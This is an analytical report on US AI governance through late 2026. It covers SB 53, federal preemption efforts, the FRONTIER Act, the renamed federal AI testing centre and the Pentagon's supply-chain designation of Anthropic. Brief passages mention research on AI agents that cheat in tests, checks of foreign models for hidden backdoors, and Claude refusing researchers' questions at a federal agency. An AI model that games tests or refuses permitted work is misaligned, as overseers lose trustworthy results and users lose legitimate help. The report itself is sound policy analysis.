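On one reading, the expert group resolved the disputed facts and so cleared the way for a law. Supporters of SB 53 encouraged this view. The law's opening findings praise the group's principles, and Wiener's office said the bill drew on the group's recommendations. Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of the bill, matched four recommendations with four of the bill's provisions.

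But SB 53, like SB 1047, selects models by the computing power used to train them and applies however people use them, both features that Newsom had criticised in the earlier bill. It also adds a test of company revenue, despite the group's warning about measures of company size. If the experts had settled which models were dangerous, SB 53 should have selected models differently from SB 1047. The legislature concedes in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may require another law.

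A defender of the first reading could reasonably say that a rough threshold matters less when it triggers only disclosure, which fits the group's advice to use computing power as a first filter. On that argument, the threshold became acceptable because the duties were lighter, not because of new facts about which models are dangerous.

On the other reading, the group gave legislators time to cut the bill's burdens. Comparing the two bills supports this, and some of the cutting happened after the experts had finished. Secure AI Project's letter describes a draft that let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covered. In the final law, the Department of Technology can only recommend such changes to the legislature. Bommasani and colleagues had called outside assessment essential, but the law leaves it optional. They had also asked for legal protection for outside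 researchers, which the law doesn't provide.

None of this shows that Newsom set up the group as a delaying tactic. During that year, Trump also revoked Biden's AI safety order, which left a larger gap for states to fill. The major developers had begun to publish safety plans voluntarily, so a duty to publish one would add little to their burden.

The second reading explains the content of the law better. The experts did contribute, but more narrowly than the first reading implies. They shifted the argument from how dangerous the models are to how little anyone outside the companies knows about them, and people who disagreed about the danger could agree that the state needed more information. Idaho's legislators had done something similar in 2019, when they dropped their test for bias and kept public inspection. California has also put off the harder decision of what to do if a company's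 own report reveals a serious danger. SB 53 gives the state no power to stop the release in that case.

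## The fight over federal override of state AI laws

Congress could override much of California's AI law with a single clause. Under the doctrine of preemption, a valid federal law takes precedence over a conflicting state law, and Congress can also forbid states to regulate a subject at all. A federal law can set a ceiling, which stops states from going further, or a floor, which sets a minimum that states can exceed. Since May 2025, supporters of a ceiling have tried to impose one through a budget bill, a defence bill, an executive order, a federal agency and an ordinary bill, but by December 2026 none of these had produced a statute.

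### A ten-year ban in a budget bill

In May 2025 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a clause to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's package of tax and spending measures. The clause would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems", as MultiState's *Congress’ Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws* reported. It exempted some laws, including those whose main purpose was to help companies deploy AI, according to R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*.

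The package was moving through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, so Republicans would not need Democratic votes. Because reconciliation is only for budget matters, the ban had to be connected to money. The House paired it with $500 million for modernising federal computer systems, Kiowa County Press reported. The Senate version pressured states directly by making money from a $42.5 billion broadband programme depend on their compliance.

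Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told the House committee that nobody thought AI should go unregulated, but that regulating it was Congress's job. Opposition came from both parties. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, held a press conference against the proposed ban on state AI laws with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, and the attorneys general of their two states. The Spokesman-Review's *Democrat Cantwell, Republican Blackburn voice opposition to 10-year moratorium* also reported that 260 state legislators had sent a letter of protest. Public Citizen, a consumer group, estimated that the ban would block at least 200 laws, on subjects from deepfakes to self-driving cars.

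On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed ban on state AI laws. By then the ban had shrunk to five years, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) calls the vote a clear rejection of federal efforts to impose a moratorium.

The vote clearly rejected that clause in that bill, but opposition to preemption was weaker than the count suggests. Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so at least 52 of them voted for removal, and some still wanted a national rule. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, soon pledged to bring the proposal back and included it in a legislative framework that September. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, reports the view that the margin owed more to how the drafters had fitted the ban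 to the reconciliation rules than to opposition to preemption. Even Blackburn later wrote her own national AI bill, and its title included the goal of ending "Regulatory Interstate Chaos".

### How the idea came back

In November 2025 House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, according to the Center for American Progress. Congress passes this defence bill every year, and members are reluctant to vote it down over one clause. That attempt failed too. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht concluded from the failure that a single influential legislator could easily block such a manoeuvre.

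Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. An executive order can instruct federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law, so this one relied on powers the president already had. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains. It also assigned David Sacks and the head of the White House science office to draft a national framework for Congress.

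Preemption lost 99 to 1 in the Senate, but it could still become a presidential priority five months later because an executive order needs no Senate vote. Its supporters had lost among rank-and-file legislators but were strong in the White House, and Leicht describes the order as their victory over the populist right inside Trump's coalition. They also had more reason to hurry, because California had enacted SB 53 in September and New York was about to adopt its own frontier AI law.

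Schattschneider expected the losers in a dispute to seek a bigger audience, and the opponents of the budget clause had done so through press conferences and letters. The supporters of preemption, who already held power, responded by venue shopping, moving to places with smaller audiences.

The framework followed on 20 March 2026 and called for Congress to set a uniform, "minimally burdensome national standard". It also called on Congress to protect children, keep electricity costs from surging, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

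On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act of 2024. Colorado had already replaced that act with a milder one based on notices to consumers, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. A state may well retreat from a law it expects to spend years defending, though the timing does not prove that the lawsuits caused the change.

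The administration also opposed AI legislation in Republican states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, had proposed a bill requiring safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections at large frontier developers. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it considered "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it did not pass the Senate. Fiefia still won a primary in June against a sitting Republican senator, by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

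Republican voters were divided too. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, surveyed almost 6,200 people for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, which had campaigned against preemption. Each respondent read about one candidate's party and position on AI and said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about candidates who wanted to limit state AI laws, while those in Michigan and Louisiana strongly opposed such candidates. Toscano and Stone warn that people are poor judges of whether they would change their vote.

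### One rule or fifty

One argument for a single federal rule is that a patchwork of state laws is hard to comply with. At a debate on 1 December 2026, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said that some laws require a website to check its users' ages, while others restrict the personal information it would need to do so. States may also define an AI product differently. Schruers argued that small firms suffer most and may leave states where compliance is too hard. He said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that he wanted a consistent national approach (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

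His association estimated that preemption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion by 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Since nearly all of the gain comes from those assumptions, the estimate adds little to the argument.

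Supporters also appeal to competition with China. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026), Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said that a patchwork of laws could disrupt innovation at a critical time for American competitiveness. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a group that generally favours light regulation, said in the same article that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep passing different laws. But according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties*, Republicans use the China argument mostly to call for less regulation and Democrats to criticise Trump for letting American chips reach China.

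Defenders of state laws reply that Congress has set no national rule to replace them. Cantwell said in 2025 that states had acted "to fill the gap" while they waited. Disagreement over preemption has already helped block federal privacy legislation, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), so a promise that Congress will act later is a weak reason to give up a state law now.

Republicans who opposed the ten-year ban on state AI regulation spoke of checks on power. Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's attorney general, said that technology moves fast and the federal government does not, so the ban would mean ten years "at the mercy of the judgment of Big Tech". The ban threatened Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which was passed to protect artists from AI impersonation. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, also wanted the ban removed, according to Broadband Breakfast's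 *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation* (2025).

Fiefia makes the traditional federalist argument that states are "laboratories of democracy", which can try different rules and show Congress which ones work. At the December debate, he said even a three-year freeze was too long, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". But he would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

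That division of labour makes sense, but it weakens the case for state frontier laws, including Fiefia's own bill. A model trained in California can do harm in Utah, and a developer cannot easily build a safer version for one state. The best argument for state frontier laws is therefore that Congress has not acted. That argument would be much weaker if Congress passed a strong law, but it would still hold if Congress only barred states from having their own.

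### Why Democrats grew warier in spring 2026

Leicht wrote early in 2026 that Democratic congressional leaders had by all accounts been somewhat sympathetic to a preemption deal the previous autumn. In late March, a week after the White House published its framework, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and five other Democratic senators introduced the GUARDRAILS Act to stop Trump's order from taking effect. Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium* (2026) lists five House Democrats as backers of a matching bill.

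On 4 June Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan had already faced significant pushback over that idea, Roll Call (2026) reported. These episodes suggest that Democratic support was weakening, but Congress held no vote that would show by how much.

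Trump's ownership of the proposal probably explains only part of the opposition. The GUARDRAILS Act targeted his order by name, and a Democrat who voted for a national framework in an election year would have handed him a victory. But the June draft did not come from the White House, which had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). It still met opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, as Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported. In June, 203 state lawmakers, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the three-year freeze.

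Democrats also had reason to wait. Leicht had predicted that they would delay, because they could probably get any law on offer in 2026 from the next Congress too, with better terms and more of the credit. In the meantime, they could campaign on the issue. They also had more to lose from preemption, because Illinois had just passed a frontier safety bill. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers.

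Trump's sponsorship probably made a compromise harder to defend, but it cannot explain resistance to a draft he had not proposed. The terms of the deal and the approaching election explain that resistance better. Most later Democratic proposals would still create national rules while letting states go further.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. Unlike the backers of the budget and defence clauses, they chose an ordinary bill that would go through committee. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Scott Peters, one of the Democrats, said he had supported the first draft to develop a better bill, and that this one offered uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

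The bill sorts companies into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of those below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety plan that meets federal minimums, and pay for a yearly outside audit |
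| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a federally licensed verifier to assess its safety work continuously |

This is stricter than SB 53 in two ways. A new Commerce Department official would set minimum safety requirements, so companies could not simply choose their own standards. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, which California cannot do. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on new findings. The company could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order.

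No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. So to withdraw Fable 5 because of an imminent catastrophe, the government would have had to give its reasons in writing. Anthropic said the government did not do this in June.

In exchange, states would lose the power to impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The summary names SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as targets, even though these laws already exist. States would keep their general laws, their protections for minors and their rules for businesses that use AI. Their attorneys general could also help enforce the federal act, which carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

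The bargain depended on neither party being able to pass a law alone, and the midterms weakened that condition. On 19 November Trahan proposed making the federal standard a minimum instead of a maximum, so that more protective state laws would survive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) noted in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the end of the month and that she might go ahead without him.

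A compromise in which federal law sets only a floor would require somebody to decide which state laws are more protective. A state might require faster incident reports than Congress does but weaker audits. Companies would also still have to follow every stricter state law, which is the problem preemption was meant to solve for them.

### What the new majorities want

In the Congress that meets in January 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles in October. She wants the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology to write safety standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Government and independent experts would test those systems continuously, and auditors would check that a developer met the standards before it released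 a model. Developers would also have to report serious incidents.

MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that the other principles cover partnerships with industry to build defensive tools, protection for children and workers, and cooperation abroad, including an emergency line to China. The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* criticizes the outline for not addressing the patchwork of state laws. The omission appears deliberate, since Cantwell has opposed overriding those laws since the 2025 ban.

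Hearings will come before legislation, because a majority can issue subpoenas without the president's signature. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Democrats also plan to investigate how the administration approved chip sales to China. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, predicts that companies will be asked how they test their models and what financial ties they have to the administration.

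Trahan has also drafted a liability bill, the CLAIM Act. If an AI system caused harm by doing something that would be unlawful for a person, the victim could bring a federal case against its developer, and state law would stay in place. Unlike safety standards, such a law would not require Congress to specify the right precautions in advance, but a court could act only after the harm, which is little help against a catastrophe.

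Democrats agree more on the need for AI rules than on what those rules should be. A party insider quoted in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) said there was no plan, just "various tribes warring in the dark". Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont who caucuses with the Democrats, wants to ban developing superintelligence, while more business-friendly members would only slow the technology down. Others would start by making California's and New York's disclosure rules national.

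Members of Congress also haven't agreed on which committees should handle AI. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee to combine the Senate's work on it. Ron Wyden, who is about to chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see details first, and Cruz said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Some incoming House committee leaders were also lobbying against a special panel in their chamber, to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

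The parties have some basis for agreement. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, worked together on a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down. Cruz has said he hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk. But this has not been enough so far. In September the Senate blocked a shutdown bill from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

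### Will anything become law?

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end a filibuster, the tactic of blocking a bill by prolonging debate, so a united Democratic caucus would need four Republican votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Before the election, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost.

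*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer the day after the election, made the boldest forecast. Shakeel Hashim suspected that a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act would pass in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. He thought it would be easy to find four Republicans to support it, because the defeat would embolden them to defy Trump. He also thought Trump might sign it, since Trump hates losing and might dismiss the advisers who had steered him wrong. He expected AI companies to soften their opposition to avoid angering Congress.

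Hashim's argument is stronger on the Senate than on the president. Four Republicans could plausibly vote to end a filibuster, since several are already sponsoring AI bills, but the argument that Trump would sign a bill rests on a guess about how he would react to defeat. The accord that leading AI executives signed with him in September consisted largely of voluntary measures, and he encouraged the industry to police itself. But McQue (2026) reports in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* that Sanders thinks Trump may be persuadable on AI safety because "he changes his mind every day".

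Lawyers who advise companies are more cautious. An analysis in the National Law Review predicts that oversight will come first and that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election. It rates bipartisan bills, such as those on children's safety and chip exports, as the most likely to pass. But it also notes that heavy losses could lead Republicans to reconsider, and that a major AI incident could change the outlook. WilmerHale also thinks an AI-enabled cyberattack could speed up action. The two forecasts therefore differ mainly on whether the election alone has changed Trump's position or whether that would take a disaster.

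There is little time on either view. Leicht expected a brief opening for legislation after the midterms, before presidential primary campaigns began in about late 2027 and candidates preferred fighting over AI to reaching a deal. He had also thought Trump would sign a bill with broad agreement in Congress, because a veto would hurt Vice President JD Vance's chances of succeeding him. If Trump refuses to sign, Democrats could attach AI rules to a spending bill or the defence bill, as Republicans tried with preemption in 2025.

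## The US government's AI testing institute and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

An office in the Commerce Department was already testing frontier models while Congress argued over who should regulate them. It needed no new law because the companies took part voluntarily. The Biden administration announced the office, the US AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration kept the institute but has renamed it twice.

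Anthropic was one of the first two companies to agree to the tests. But in early 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, declared the company a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic had refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its models.

### One testing body, three names

EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an entry in an online reference work, puts the institute's initial budget at $10 million and its consortium at more than 280 members, including the major AI developers. The institute had no power to regulate them. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and it later tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with Britain's institute.

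On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US government's AI testing institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators, MeriTalk reported. An advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, however, said the core mission was continuing under a new name with support from both parties, according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

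In late September 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that the order defined the new term as the same technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, but also asked officials to work on a new definition. The order led to CAISI's third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

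| | AI Safety Institute | CAISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | November 2023 to June 2025 | June 2025 to autumn 2026 | Since autumn 2026 |
| Testing agreements | OpenAI and Anthropic | Google, Microsoft and xAI added | Voluntary agreements still in the mandate |
| Published work | Joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Britain; draft guidelines | Assessments of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2; joint work with Britain | Draft guidance on measuring how much AI adds to a user's abilities; practices for handling incidents in training and testing |

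The second renaming changed almost nothing except the vocabulary. In June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce told the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the current mandate, which repeats that passage almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

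The first renaming also changed the centre's work. It is now industry's main contact in government, assesses models from rival countries, including for hidden backdoors, and tracks how widely people adopt those models. Before American models are released, it still tests whether they could help with hacking, biological attacks or chemical weapons. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that this testing began under Biden. The centre has also published research on AI agents that cheat in tests, which is relevant to concerns about losing control of such systems. The number of companies with testing agreements rose from two to five.

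These lists show that the work continued, but not how good it was or whether officials steered the centre away from awkward subjects. The centre's mandate is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", which could discourage research on dangers that nobody has yet demonstrated. NIST's page on the centre gives no budget or headcount, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether its resources have kept pace with its workload.

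### The June 2026 order and the model behind it

The executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the most sensitive part of testing to agencies other than CAISI, whose mandate covers unclassified evaluations. The National Security Agency chooses models for the 30-day review based on a classified hacking test that involves the departments of War, Treasury, Homeland Security and Commerce, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. Davis Wright Tremaine expected the agencies to draw on CAISI's expertise, but the centre does not make the final decision.

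Most of the order's firm instructions apply to the government. Agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. They also had to strengthen their own networks, set up a clearinghouse for AI-related cybersecurity and give state and local authorities more access to defensive tools. The attorney general was to prioritise prosecutions of people who use AI to break into computers. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Latham & Watkins, called the order "light-touch", while Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) described it as the administration's biggest step towards federal oversight of AI. Both descriptions are fair because the administration had done so little to oversee AI before.

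The main prompt for the order seems to have been Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic introduced in April 2026 and restricted to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking. The White House named Mythos when it explained the order, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Trump Signs AI Model Executive Order*. CNN's *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* reported that such models had "spooked government and Wall Street". TechYes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026) reports that in May, before the order, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI review their models before release. The concern extended to Europe, where the European Commission confirmed its own agreement for access to Mythos the day before Trump signed, PPC Land reported.

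Trump was due to sign a broader version of the order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that he changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, who had by then left the White House, and from technology executives. According to a source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks secured the 30-day limit and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it compulsory.

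Mythos is therefore the best explanation for the order's timing and its focus on hacking. Officials became keen to see powerful models early, but the administration still did not support AI regulation in general. Trump and Sacks continued to resist any standing duty on companies to show their models. The administration had already kept the testing centre for over a year before Mythos appeared, so the model cannot explain that decision.

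### What Trump said about superintelligence

Trump's public position shifted less steadily. In September 2026, after two Anthropic researchers warned that AI could lead to human extinction, he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated fears, according to CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026). On 29 September, he announced an accord with AI executives covering internal and external reviews of their technology, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). He also created a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence and gave it 120 days to recommend a federal response to AI's risks and opportunities.

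Days after his party's defeat in the November midterms, Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence". The Daily Beast's *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders* connects the post to his support for data centres. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the technology was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements". He added that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Yonhap's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*.

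The next day, back in Washington, Trump said, "Problem is, it may be too super." He announced that he and President Xi Jinping of China would agree on "joint guardrails", because "there really is no third place" in the field, Chang, Ordoñez and Myre (2026) reported in *The latest from Trump's press conference*. He did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

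Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, whereas Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI. His remark is therefore weak evidence that he shares those researchers' fears. It was still a departure, because he had usually treated restrictions as helping China. The two November speeches are also more compatible than they look, since a leader can reject global rules and still want a private deal with the only serious competitor.

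Administration officials were expected to use the new vocabulary. When a fault grounded flights across the country on 13 November, a reporter asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin whether AI might be to blame. "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," Mullin replied. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, thought Mullin almost seemed to be joking. Using the president's word is an easy way for a government office like CAISSI to show loyalty, but the Pentagon asked Anthropic for something harder to give.

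### Two forbidden uses

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers already allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of Claude in weapons that kill without human control.

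Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts that neither side disputed. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael spent three months exchanging emails and draft contract language.

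Amodei's case was partly technical. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Anthropic also believed that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", so a contract allowing every lawful use would allow too much.

The Pentagon mainly objected to a supplier setting limits at all. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the concerns were "understandable" but that the department had other suppliers, who would never hold "any veto power" over it. This argument is serious because elected governments answer to voters for how they fight, while companies don't, and because a commander needs to know before an operation starts that the software will work. But it is an argument for buying from another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered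 to help the Pentagon switch.

Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then barred all military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", as Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) reports. The formal finding that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk came only on 3 March.

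### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. One suit, before Lin in San Francisco, concerned a military procurement law. The other went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, and concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, according to a court brief from Anthropic (2026). Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act, saying it would not lightly override the Pentagon's judgement during an active military conflict.

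Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond before the penalty. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door once the military had installed it. Its remaining argument was a lack of "trust", based largely on Anthropic's criticism of the department in the press. Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after it declared the company a risk, telling Anthropic "we are very close here".

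On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government. The majority held that the 2018 act required only a reasonable finding of risk and that the risk need not come from bad intentions, according to Steptoe's analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority did not dispute Lin's view that the military procurement law does require a bad motive, or her finding that Anthropic had none. The two courts could therefore reach opposite results on the statutes without contradicting each other, but they disagreed about free speech, because the D.C. Circuit also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims.

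The D.C. Circuit and Judge Lin also weighed similar evidence differently. The D.C. Circuit cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Lin had discussed such refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and found no sign that the agency suspected malice or disliked how Anthropic fixed the problem. The D.C. Circuit also relied on a claim that Anthropic had said one possible operation would break its terms, although Amodei had said publicly that the company never objected to particular operations. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not control Claude after delivery, but the majority thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply altered updates.

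That last point applies to every company that trains a model for the military. If the ability to change an update is a security risk, the Pentagon could exclude any AI supplier it distrusts. The majority responds that judging such risks is the defence secretary's job, and judges usually defer to the executive on military matters.

In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Unless the court reverses the ruling, the designation under the 2018 act stands, and military contractors who rely on Claude risk breaching their contracts. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from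 the wider ban, though Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

### Was it a test of loyalty?

For months the Pentagon and Anthropic argued about contract wording, and Hegseth raised no complaint about the safety of the models when he met Amodei. The political language came when the talks failed. Trump's post presented Anthropic's contract terms as an attack from the left. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company for its "arrogance", and her findings support the view that the government punished Anthropic for defying it in public.

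They give less support to the view that party allegiance was the reason. In 2025 Sacks had held Amodei's endorsement of Kamala Harris against the company, but Lin described retaliation for criticising the administration's views on AI, which a Republican executive could also have done. The break was also not complete. The government was still discussing Mythos with Anthropic in August. Yadav's *Trump officially renames Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* reports that Amodei was one of six technology executives who signed with Trump at the White House four days after the company lost in the D.C. Circuit.

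Anthropic also drew support in court from more than one political camp. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, retired military officers, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which, like the administration, wants a single federal rulebook on AI, also signed one. In October, seventeen former national security officials called the designation politically motivated, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They had served under presidents of both parties, though the best known, such as Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, had worked for Democrats.

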